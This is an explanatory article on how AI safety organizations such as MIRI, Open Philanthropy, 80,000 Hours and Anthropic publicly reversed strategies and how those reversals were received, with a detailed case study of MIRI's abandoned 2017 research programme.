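# Public strategy reversals by AI safety organizations and how they were received

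## The organizations, and what counts as a public reversal

AI safety organizations are charities, funders, research groups and companies whose founders set out to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as deliberate misuse or the loss of human control over very capable systems. The field is young and has no proven method for making such systems safe, so these organizations have had to bet on research programmes, partnerships and career advice long before anyone could tell which would work. Since 2020 several have announced a change of strategy, and others have faced public pressure to make one. Observers disagree about whether announcing such a change should raise or lower their trust in an organization.

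Much of the argument concerns four organizations, which differ enormously in size and in whom they need to persuade.

### The four organizations

The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. For about two decades its staff mainly did alignment research, technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. MIRI (2025) says that this period ended around 2022 and that it has worked since then to raise an alarm. Its staff now argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods, and that governments must stop the race towards it. MIRI is small. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and had roughly seven full-time people on communications, plus a team that studies how states could agree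 on a halt and verify it. MIRI used to address mostly researchers and sympathetic donors. It now also addresses legislators and the general public, whom it reached in 2025 through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away other people's money. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it grew out of a 2011 collaboration between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the Open Philanthropy name in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent of GiveWell in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name on 18 November 2025 because it wanted to advise many donors instead of mainly one couple. Its causes include AI safety, global health and farm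 animal welfare. It has more than 150 staff, and Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put its giving so far at $7 billion, with $2 billion expected in 2026. Its audience is wealthy donors and grantees, and grantees have an obvious reason to be careful about criticizing their funder.

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, when they were leaving Oxford and couldn't find a good answer to which careers help the world most. The name refers to the working hours in a typical career. 80,000 Hours now has more than 50 full-time staff, counts over 10 million readers of its website and has advised more than 7,500 people one-to-one. It aims chiefly at people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries who are able to put social impact first. More than 3,000 people have told the organization that they changed their plans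 because of it. Some readers go on to work at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models.

Anthropic is one of those companies. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded it in January 2021, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now its chief executive and president. They wanted safety at the centre of the research and the products, according to Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026), and Dario Amodei has said he hoped the company's existence would push competitors to become more like it. In April 2022 it had a team of around 40 (Financial Express, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, 2026). It has since grown far more than the other three. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives revenue of $6.6 million per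 employee over twelve months. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which implies a staff of 5,000 or more. The company answers to customers, shareholders, governments and employees, and only some of these care about its safety record.

People disagree about whether Anthropic belongs on a list of safety organizations. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing it and other developers, Moran reports, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. MIRI counts it among the companies whose race has to stop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus for its stock-market listing that the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, it will not slow down unless the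 rest of the industry does. Yet at the listing in November 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Defenders can also point out that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports. Anthropic can be included without a verdict on its record, because its founders gave safety as their reason for starting it and it made a specific public safety promise that it later withdrew.

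### Ties between them

There are funding ties among these four organizations. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite what it called strong reservations about MIRI's research, then $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017). It gave another $7,703,750 in 2020. In early 2026 Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's giving, gave MIRI $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

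Holden Karnofsky has held roles at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic. He co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, which in March 2017 announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI that gave him a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whom he later married. He left the OpenAI board in 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, where he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). The promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew was part of that policy.

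Karnofsky addressed the conflict of interest in the discussion under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), which was about an earlier position at a think tank. He wrote that readers would have to decide how to weigh the conflict, and that nearly everything he advocates would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares he is exposed to. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though Smith also describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives with money to give away.

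The cases are less independent than they look, because the same few people made several of the decisions, and many of those who praise or condemn one organization have worked for another, taken money from it or lived with people who work there. This doesn't prove that anyone judged badly or in bad faith.

### Defining a public reversal

A public reversal is an organization's open statement that it is dropping or changing a main strategy, position or piece of advice. Outsiders must be able to read and date the statement. MIRI's turn away from alignment research qualifies, even though MIRI still supports a small amount of it in-house, because that research had been its main reason to exist.

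Silent drift does not count as a public reversal, because the organization changes its conduct without announcing it and outsiders have to piece the change together. Outsiders had this difficulty with Karnofsky's place on the OpenAI board. Someone eventually asked about it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, under the title *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. Without a statement, outsiders cannot tell whether a seat lapsed routinely or because of a loss of faith.

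Some changes are gradual and only partly open. EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* describes how the organization put great emphasis in its early years on "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and has favoured direct work since around 2015. Hardly anyone would call that change secret, but it is hard to date to a single moment.

An organization can also put more emphasis on something it already believed in. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted most of its effort to AI, which it had ranked as the most pressing problem since 2016. Other causes lost some attention, and people working on them may well have felt the shift as a reversal, but 80,000 Hours retracted no earlier claim. Coefficient Giving's name change belongs in the same category, since the organization said its mission had not changed.

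A change of staff is not in itself a public reversal. When the seven founders of Anthropic quit OpenAI, in part over safety, they acted on their own judgment, and OpenAI did not announce a change in its position. Karnofsky's move to Anthropic likewise did not commit Open Philanthropy to anything. People who disagree with their employer are the most likely to leave, so such moves are weak evidence of what an organization really thinks, though critics often cite them as evidence.

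### Admitting error and citing changed circumstances

An organization that reverses itself usually explains why, and the explanation strongly affects how people judge the reversal. An organization admits error when it says its earlier decision was wrong given what it could have known at the time. For example, a charity that funded a laboratory in return for yearly safety audits would be admitting error if it later wrote, "The contract gave us no way to enforce the audits. Our lawyer warned us before we signed, and we should have listened."

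An organization gives a changed-circumstances reason when it says its earlier decision was sound but events have since changed what is best. The same charity might instead write: "The laboratory kept its word for four years. Then a new owner cancelled the audits, which we had no reason to expect. We still think we were right to sign, but we are ending the grant."

The first letter gives readers a reason to doubt the charity's past judgment. A true letter of the second kind doesn't, so an organization will be tempted to write one whether or not it is true. Readers can check such a letter by looking for warnings from the time of the original decision. Within weeks of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for example, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy was lending OpenAI its endorsement. An early warning doesn't settle the matter,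 since someone objects to nearly every large decision, but it does rule out the excuse that nobody could have thought of the problem.

Many failures fit neither letter. Researchers try a promising idea, it doesn't work, and they stop. Nothing outside the organization has changed, and the original bet may have been reasonable given the odds. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post asked which past projects MIRI considered failures but justifiable given what it knew at the time. That is a better question than whether a project failed, but it is much harder for an outsider to answer.

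### Timeline

The five cases overlap in time. Two of them, the OpenAI grant and the advice on jobs, only partly fit the definition of a public reversal, because much of the call for change came from outside the organizations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces its $30 million grant to OpenAI; Karnofsky is to join the board |
| 2017 | MIRI takes on new research projects that rely more on hands-on programming |
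| December 2020 | MIRI announces that it is giving up the 2017 projects as its main effort |
| 2021 | Karnofsky leaves OpenAI's board |
| 2021–2022 | MIRI scales back its alignment research while it reconsiders its strategy |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with a commitment to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| January 2024 | MIRI publishes a strategy that puts policy and public communication ahead of research |
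| July 2024 | Forum users press 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI vacancies off its job board |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the stock market; Dario Amodei promises to pace training and deployment |

### How to observe the reception, and why each measure misleads

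Credibility is how much a given audience relies on an organization's judgment and word. It can rise with one audience and fall with another. Nobody measures it directly, so outsiders can only infer it from a few signs.

The most plentiful evidence of how reversals were received is votes and comments on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a similar site with a stronger interest in AI. Both sites let users vote posts up or down and give more weight to established users' votes. The voters are self-selected people who already care about these organizations and often know the staff. The first commenter under Hoffman's post, for example, began by disclosing a friendship with the person who was the main link between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. Upvotes are also ambiguous, because a reader may upvote an announcement for its frankness while thinking much less of the organization. Comments come with reasons,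 but people with strong feelings write most of them.

Donations are hard to interpret as a measure of how a reversal was received. MIRI's fundraiser of December 2025, its first since 2019, raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, which could be read as an unfavorable verdict on its change of direction. But MIRI notes that it was the largest fundraiser in its history and that 195 of roughly 350 donors were new. It adds that cryptocurrency prices were down that winter, and that donors with crypto wealth had supported it in earlier booms. MIRI then received the $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These two people supplied nearly four-fifths of the combined total, so it mostly reflects what they think.

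Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month that it withdrew its commitment to pause. Its valuation reached $965 billion by May, and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Investors were buying revenue growth, and some may have preferred the company without a commitment to pause.

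Departures are an imperfect measure of disagreement, though they seem more telling because leaving a job is a sacrifice. People rarely leave for one reason and seldom publish all their reasons, while others disagree but stay for the salary, the shares or the hope of changing things from within. Some departures also follow from the reversal itself, because an organization that closes a research programme has less work for the people who ran it. After MIRI scaled back, its 2022 spending was its lowest between 2019 and 2024.

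Press coverage measures attention, which journalists give for their own reasons. MIRI described the reviews of its book as polarized, but few newspaper readers would have known that MIRI once had a different strategy, so most could not have been reacting to the change.

Access to policymakers comes closest to what MIRI now wants, but the evidence for it comes mostly from MIRI itself. MIRI says that its conversations with policymakers have become more productive, that members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, and that a Canadian parliamentary committee invited its chief executive to testify. These are real signs of interest, but they came as politicians were paying more attention to AI in general, which would have given MIRI some access whatever it had said about its past. Access can also shrink for unrelated reasons. The US administration moved to restrict Anthropic's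 government business after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, a dispute unrelated to its promise to pause.

None of these measures can show what would have happened if the organization had not acted as it did. There is no way to know, for example, how MIRI's donors would have responded if it had kept quiet about its failed research. Psychologists can avoid this problem in an experiment by varying the admission and holding everything else constant. With a real organization, the best available check is whether several of these measures change together soon after the announcement, and whether anything else could have caused the change.

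## Three views of what a public reversal shows

Observers who agree on the facts of a reversal can still disagree about what it shows, and most lean towards one of three views. On the credit view, openly changing course is evidence of good judgment and should earn trust. On the accountability view, a failed strategy is evidence of poor judgment, and the people behind it should lose influence whether or not they admit the failure. On the sceptical view, announcing a change is easy, so only later conduct should count.

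### The credit view

Holders of the credit view judge an organization mainly by how quickly it notices its mistakes and whether it discloses them, because anyone working on an unsolved problem will often be wrong. MIRI endorsed this view in the January 2024 update that put policy ahead of research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI's identity should contain little beyond care for humanity's future and some shared intuitions about AI, and that if an old belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, "we should just ditch the failed belief ...".

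MIRI's early history is a good argument for this attitude. Its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the question, decided he had been completely wrong, and moved MIRI to alignment work around 2003. If he had defended the original plan, MIRI might have spent two decades hastening what it now regards as a lethal technology. A reader of the 2024 update praised the "impressive epistemic humility" of its latest change. A critic could reply that MIRI has changed its main focus about four times since 2003, and that an organization with better judgment would have needed fewer corrections.

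Public lists of mistakes apply the same idea to smaller matters. GiveWell keeps one with more than 40 entries, and has tried especially to include mistakes that might lead donors to reconsider giving to it. The blogger Scott Alexander describes his list, Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, as "an aid for anyone trying to assess my credibility later". Giving Green, a younger organization that recommends climate charities, says in *Our Mistakes* (2022) that other effective altruist organizations inspired its list.

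A list is most useful when the organization goes back to its old entries. GiveWell admitted in 2018 that it had left most of its recent research on aid programmes unpublished, and said it planned to make progress in 2020. In 2023 it acknowledged that it had posted no update in 2020. By November 2025 it had nearly doubled its publishing over a year, but 22 grant pages were still unpublished three months after approval, eight of them after more than six months. GiveWell reported these figures itself, and donors can compare them with its earlier promises.

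Outside checks can find what an organization misses. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* says the worst mistake the organization discovered in 2019 was having been too credulous about its own influence. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at its main funder, contacted some of the people whose career changes it had counted among its greatest successes. Some of them said 80,000 Hours had played a much smaller role than it had claimed, and Cotra estimated that it had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours published this and tightened its standards, as the credit view recommends, but only after a funder with access and a reason to look had found the problem.

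80,000 Hours last updated that list in early 2023. It now reflects on its mistakes internally and directs readers to its organizational reviews. 80,000 Hours' *Our impact and credibility* still includes the summary of mistakes under the heading of transparency, so the organization may be getting some credit for a list it no longer maintains. Many entries on these lists are also about fairly minor failures, such as unmonitored web forms or late reports. An organization can admit all of these without asking whether its main strategy was a mistake.

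### The accountability view

Fowler, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, gave a blunt version of the accountability view in 2024. He was writing about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and he argued from three premises:

1. It is increasingly clear that OpenAI does not give safety enough priority over making its systems more capable.
2. This was the default outcome, since companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power. Fowler later added that people should distrust an altruistic promise when breaking it will pay extremely well and nobody can do much to enforce it.
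3. Decision-makers who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have no skin in the game.

Fowler concluded that everyone involved in recommending the grant "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future". He added that objective third parties might need to re-evaluate every other major decision those people had helped make, and he named Karnofsky and Christiano. An admission of error would not change this, because his complaint is about the quality of a decision made in 2017.

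A commenter called Buck summarized Fowler's claim as saying that the grant was so obviously bad in advance that people should think much less of everyone who made it. Fowler accepted the summary. Buck considered this a legitimate kind of argument but said Fowler had come nowhere near proving it. Open Philanthropy had justified the grant mainly by the influence it expected over OpenAI's safety and governance, so OpenAI's later behaviour doesn't show that the attempt was foolish. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, betting markets gave a substantial chance that he would stay out, and if he had, few critics would now call the board seat useless. Another commenter mostly agreed with all three premises but rejected the conclusion, because something can be hard to influence and still worth trying to influence. That commenter suspected the grant had done net harm but thought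 it had looked like a great bet beforehand.

The third premise also met resistance. One reader pointed out that many of these decision-makers already believe AI could kill them along with everyone else, and it is hard to see what further stake they need. The same reader doubted that anyone making a grant worries about being excluded from the field seven years later. Ben Pace replied that people worry all the time about how a decision will eventually affect their reputation. That seems right, but it supports a much milder penalty than Fowler proposed.

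Ebenezer Dukakis objected that Fowler was looking for scapegoats. If the grant was a big mistake, Dukakis argued, people need a detailed investigation of what went wrong, and that will go better if the grantmakers cooperate. They have little reason to cooperate if their critics have already decided to remove them. Dukakis cited blameless postmortems, in which software engineers look for the causes of a failure without accusing anyone, on the theory that people who fear punishment stop reporting problems. Dukakis also thought that a field that removed its leaders after every mistake would always have inexperienced ones.

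Another commenter replied that blameless inquiries make sense when a manager is responsible for the staff under review, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable to. Dukakis agreed that this changed things, and said a demand for an investigation or an apology would be easier to support. A foundation has no voters or customers who can remove its leaders, and its grantees have reason to keep quiet, so loss of reputation may be the only penalty.

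The penalty for a visible failure can still fall on the wrong people. Joe Collman noted that critics see the bets a funder makes but seldom the good ones it passes up. A funder that loses standing after each visible failure will learn to make safe, middling grants. Dukakis also doubted that critics would apply the penalty evenly. MIRI had failed by its own standards to create good alignment researchers and was now moving into advocacy, but Dukakis couldn't imagine LessWrong users upvoting a demand to keep MIRI away from AI safety communications.

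A narrower version of the accountability view is more convincing than Fowler's. One commenter suggested looking at how leaders had treated their critics. A leader who called the decision close and let opponents make their case may deserve to stay, but one who used their position to make opponents look stupid should not be excused for having been wrong. Fowler himself came to agree that people who had "predicted this problem at the time" would make better judges than supposedly objective outsiders. Identifying those people requires a written record of their predictions. When someone asked for such predictions, one commenter claimed to have argued publicly since 2018 against trying to influence AI companies from within, and offered people at those companies as witnesses.

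### The sceptical view

In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017), Hoffman compares organizations that assess themselves to a three-year-old whose parents gave her a chart on which she could earn stickers for good behaviour. One morning she covered the whole chart with stickers herself, apparently expecting her parents to be proud. Hoffman recommends "insisting on audits for actual results (not just predictions)" before anyone gives such organizations more money or responsibility. He accepts that audits will slow funding for good programmes, but thinks that without them most of the money will go to worthless ones.

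One of Hoffman's examples shows why a sceptic would distrust the reason an organization gives for a change. VillageReach, which worked on immunization logistics in Mozambique, was GiveWell's top-rated charity from 2009 until late 2011 and received over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell said on its public page that it had dropped the charity because the project could not use much more money. When Hoffman asked by email why there was no retrospective, GiveWell told him that it had found problems in how VillageReach expanded the programme, and reasons to doubt its own original conclusion about the pilot. If Hoffman's account is right, GiveWell publicly attributed the change to new circumstances and left out its doubts about its earlier judgment. Hoffman writes as a critic, but he also says that GiveWell does unusually well for a major funder.

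Some organizations recommend scepticism about themselves. In *Our mistakes*, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, advises readers to look directly at its work "rather than just taking our word for things".

Some announcements are more credible than others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, described in 2023 how governments and companies can make their intentions in AI believable. It defined costly signals as statements or actions that will lose the sender political support, reputation or money if it backs down. A public commitment can be a costly signal if somebody will notice and object when the sender breaks it. Other examples are spending money on testing facilities and agreeing to checks that will keep requiring resources for years. By this standard, saying "we have learned from this"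 is very weak evidence of an organization's intentions. Closing a programme or giving an outside auditor access is stronger evidence, because the organization gives something up even if it is insincere.

However, an organization's conduct takes time to become clear, and outsiders can't see much of it, so donors and job applicants usually have to decide before they have that evidence.

### An illustrative calculation

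The numbers in this example are invented, only to show where the views differ. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an organization has good judgment. Its main strategy then fails, which had a 30% chance of happening if its judgment is good and a 60% chance if it is poor. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the observer's estimate drops to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or 33%.

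The organization now admits that the strategy failed. Suppose that good organizations admit a failure with probability 0.4 and poor ones with probability 0.2. The admission is twice as likely from a good organization, which cancels the effect of the failure and brings the estimate back to 50%. If the organization had kept quiet, the estimate would have dropped further, to about 27%.

| Assumption | After the failure | After the admission |
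|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | 33% | 50% |
| Poor organizations admit failure just as readily (0.4 for both) | 33% | 33% |
| A good organization would have foreseen the failure (0.1 if good, 0.6 if poor) | 14% | 25% |
| The failure was mostly bad luck (0.5 if good, 0.6 if poor) | 45% | 63% |

The sceptic disputes the 0.2, arguing that poor organizations will also start making admissions once they learn that audiences reward them. The estimate will then stay at 33% until there is conduct to judge. Fowler disputes the 0.3, arguing that if OpenAI's direction really was the default outcome, people with good judgment would seldom have made a bet that failed in this way. On this view, even a sincere admission leaves the estimate at half its starting value. Holders of the credit view think the problem is hard enough for good and poor organizations to fail almost equally often, and that admissions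 are hard to fake. With the figures in the last row, an organization that fails and says so ends up more trusted than at the start.

The calculation leaves out deterrence. Someone could accept the 50% figure and still want the decision-makers to lose influence, so that the next funder is more careful.

### The questions that divide the views

Five questions decide which view fits a particular reversal.

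1. Can outsiders check the stated reason? Anyone can confirm that a law has passed or a competitor has released a model. Hardly anyone can confirm what happened in a board meeting or an unpublished research project, and there the sceptical view has more force.

2. Does the organization admit error, or only say that the strategy failed? An admission of error earns the most under the credit view, but it also concedes the accountability view's main charge.

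3. Does conduct change as far as the reason implies? If a funder says that it misjudged one partner because it trusted promises it couldn't enforce, it ought to look again at its other partners. A funder that drops one grant and keeps five like it either doesn't believe its own explanation or hasn't thought it through.

4. Did other people rely on the old position? 80,000 Hours has described a one-to-one call, some time before 2019, in which its adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person it advised published work in that area and later regretted it, fearing that it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. A frank statement afterwards can warn other people, but it can't retract the research. The more people have acted on a position, the stronger the case for holding someone accountable.

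5. Whose trust is at stake? A researcher may admire an organization that drops its plans when the evidence changes. A regulator who has counted on one of those plans as a promise has good reason to trust it less.

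## MIRI abandons its main research programme, 2017 to 2022

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had focused on most since 2017 had largely failed. It had kept most of that research private, so hardly anyone outside MIRI could judge whether the work had failed, or why.

### What MIRI was trying to build

Developers train nearly all modern AI by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a system's internal numbers in many small steps so that it does slightly better on its training examples. Nobody designs the resulting mechanisms, and researchers have great trouble working out what they do. MIRI's leaders thought such a system would be too opaque to align once it became very capable, so in 2017 they began looking for an alternative.

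Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the work in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*. The most ambitious part was a search for new foundations for optimization, the process by which a system finds solutions that score well on some goal. These foundations had to be transparent and alignable from the start. Soares didn't expect them to be as fast or convenient as gradient descent, but he wanted them to apply about as widely. MIRI's staff also looked for parts of thinking that people could fully understand, and ran software experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had coded before.

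Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. At ten he was baffled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. By twenty he understood it, because later mathematicians had worked out concepts that he could learn. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "aiming" an AI at a goal. Outsiders can't easily see this kind of progress. Soares conceded that for the time being they would have to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations, so even full publication would have left plenty of room for doubt.

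Even so, he wrote in 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon". The work had begun about three years earlier as a colleague's hunch.

### The decision not to publish

Soares also announced that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

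One reason was that MIRI's ideas might help other people build dangerous systems sooner. Soares thought MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and so makes a computer's calculations more trustworthy but no faster. But publishing them might do harm if they were more like probability theory, which can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. He thought it very difficult to tell in advance which of the two they would resemble.

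Soares's other reasons concerned productivity. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought when they expected to share the results, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining unfinished ideas also took time, and Soares doubted that readers got much from the explanations.

He acknowledged that MIRI would get less feedback and find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved their money. He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full, but thought it could withstand them because money was less of a constraint than it had been.

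These are serious reasons, and it would be unfair to treat the policy as a way of hiding poor work. But Soares also saw an advantage in researchers feeling less pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Having to do so is unpleasant, but it is one of the main ways researchers find out that their intuitions are wrong.

Under the new policy, donors lost a way to check MIRI's progress. Eight months earlier, in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the researcher Scott Garrabrant had taken over from Soares the job of publicly predicting how much progress MIRI would make that year in each research area. Anyone could compare predictions like these with later papers. An independent reviewer also published a yearly donor guide that compared each AI safety organization's output with its spending. The reviewer called MIRI the largest group working purely on existential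 risk from AI in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), but the new policy meant that this comparison would work badly for MIRI.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI (2019) asked donors for $1 million. It had hired eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was about to bring the research team to 20. It expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed by how long the groundwork was taking, but he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. For example, he and his colleagues would realize that order theory, the mathematics of how things rank relative to each other, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He expected exciting results on central alignment problems "reasonably soon".

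Donors had little besides their trust in Soares by which to judge this report. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that just over 259 donors gave $601,120, well short of the goal. Some people may have held back because of the secrecy, but the fundraising total can't confirm this.

A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He didn't know why, and he named three possible causes:

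- MIRI might have carried out the work badly.
- The problem might simply be very hard.
- The underlying theory might be flawed.

Outsiders couldn't tell whether the programme had failed because of bad execution, a problem that was too hard, or a flaw in the theory, and Soares said that he couldn't either. Bad execution would count against MIRI's management, and donors would want to know about it before funding another programme. If the problem was too hard, the failure reflects less on MIRI, and other groups should be wary of trying the same thing. Outside experts are good at finding flaws in a theory, so a flaw would be evidence that the nondisclosure policy had set MIRI back by years.

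MIRI could decide to stop without settling the question because Soares thought the field had a deadline, the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. If a project is moving too slowly to finish by then, its staff do better to try something with a real chance, even if the project might have succeeded eventually. Soares had already written in 2018 that haste was essential and that many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by how fast AI was advancing, so the main change by 2020 was in his view of MIRI's own pace.

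In the announcement, Soares said that a bet had failed. He did not attribute the decision to changed circumstances or say that MIRI should have known better than to make the bet. The announcement was unusually blunt for a charity reporting to donors, but MIRI also published a milder version in a shorter news round-up, where it wrote only that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

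The gap between the two reports is harder to judge. Soares may have described his impressions honestly both times, since research can feel promising until shortly before people give up on it, and his 2019 report did mention his disappointment. But he was writing in an appeal for money to expand the team, which encourages optimism. Internal notes from 2019 might show which explanation is better, but MIRI hasn't offered them. It could have let a trusted outsider read the work in confidence, since Soares had listed sharing findings with selected groups as an option under the policy.

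### What MIRI kept

The reversal covered only part of MIRI's work. MIRI continued with agent foundations, its older theoretical research into what it means for a system to reason, plan and pursue goals when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2020 it singled out Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's model of reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. Some staff were trying to rescue the 2017 projects, while others moved to new experiments or left. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind those projects.

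MIRI's leaders also wrote that growing more pessimistic about their own approach had not made them less pessimistic about the alternatives, and that their next projects probably wouldn't resemble anything popular outside MIRI. This is consistent, because their objections to other approaches never depended on having a better one. But in 2018 they had written that they didn't expect their own research to die soon, and by 2020 they had given it up as their main effort. That is a reason to trust their forecasts about research somewhat less, including their forecasts that other groups will fail.

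### Money and reception

MIRI's spending in 2020 came to slightly above $7.4 million. It had estimated $6.8 million, and it attributed most of the difference to moving staff and taking precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. By December it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied more than two-thirds of the total. (The sum is smaller than the $7.7 million grant Open Philanthropy made that year, presumably because it paid in instalments.)

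All this money arrived before the announcement, so it does not show what funders thought of the news. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, saying that it already had strong support and would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. Its next fundraiser came five years later, so small donors had no obvious occasion to respond to the announcement when it was made.

The clearest early reaction was confusion about what had ended. One forum user started a discussion by saying that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. Another thought the update meant that MIRI had dropped a secret attempt at a new type of AI and would carry on with agent foundations. Someone replied by quoting MIRI's talk of "regrouping" and of perhaps committing to "an entirely new approach", which made it sound as if most of the effort would go into that. A MIRI employee then clarified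 that MIRI was scaling back only the projects it had begun in 2017. The person who started the discussion explained that they had used "agent foundations" more broadly, to mean any research into the basic nature of agency.

Part of this was confusion over terminology. But MIRI had described the 2017 projects only as its "largest focus" of recent years, and most of its other research was private too, so readers couldn't tell how much of MIRI would remain without the projects.

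### "Death with Dignity"

MIRI had no settled public strategy in 2021 and 2022. In November 2021 it published a discussion in which someone asked Yudkowsky how he would redeploy the field's researchers if he could dictate their work. He first answered that he didn't know. He had a few ideas for machine learning experiments, but they would need a large, trustworthy team that kept its results secret, so he was evidently still open to private research despite the failure of the 2017 programme.

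On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He argued that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people working on it should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. Pursuing dignity therefore still meant trying to make survival more likely, not giving up. He wanted to give people an achievable goal when every plan looked almost certain to fail, so that they wouldn't talk themselves into believing in bad plans.

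Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that MIRI hadn't solved alignment and at least knew it. He said he didn't regret trying, because nobody could have been sure beforehand that the problem was too hard. This defends the original decision as reasonable given what MIRI knew, and suggests that the work failed because the problem was too hard. But he was writing about alignment as a whole and offered no new evidence about the 2017 projects.

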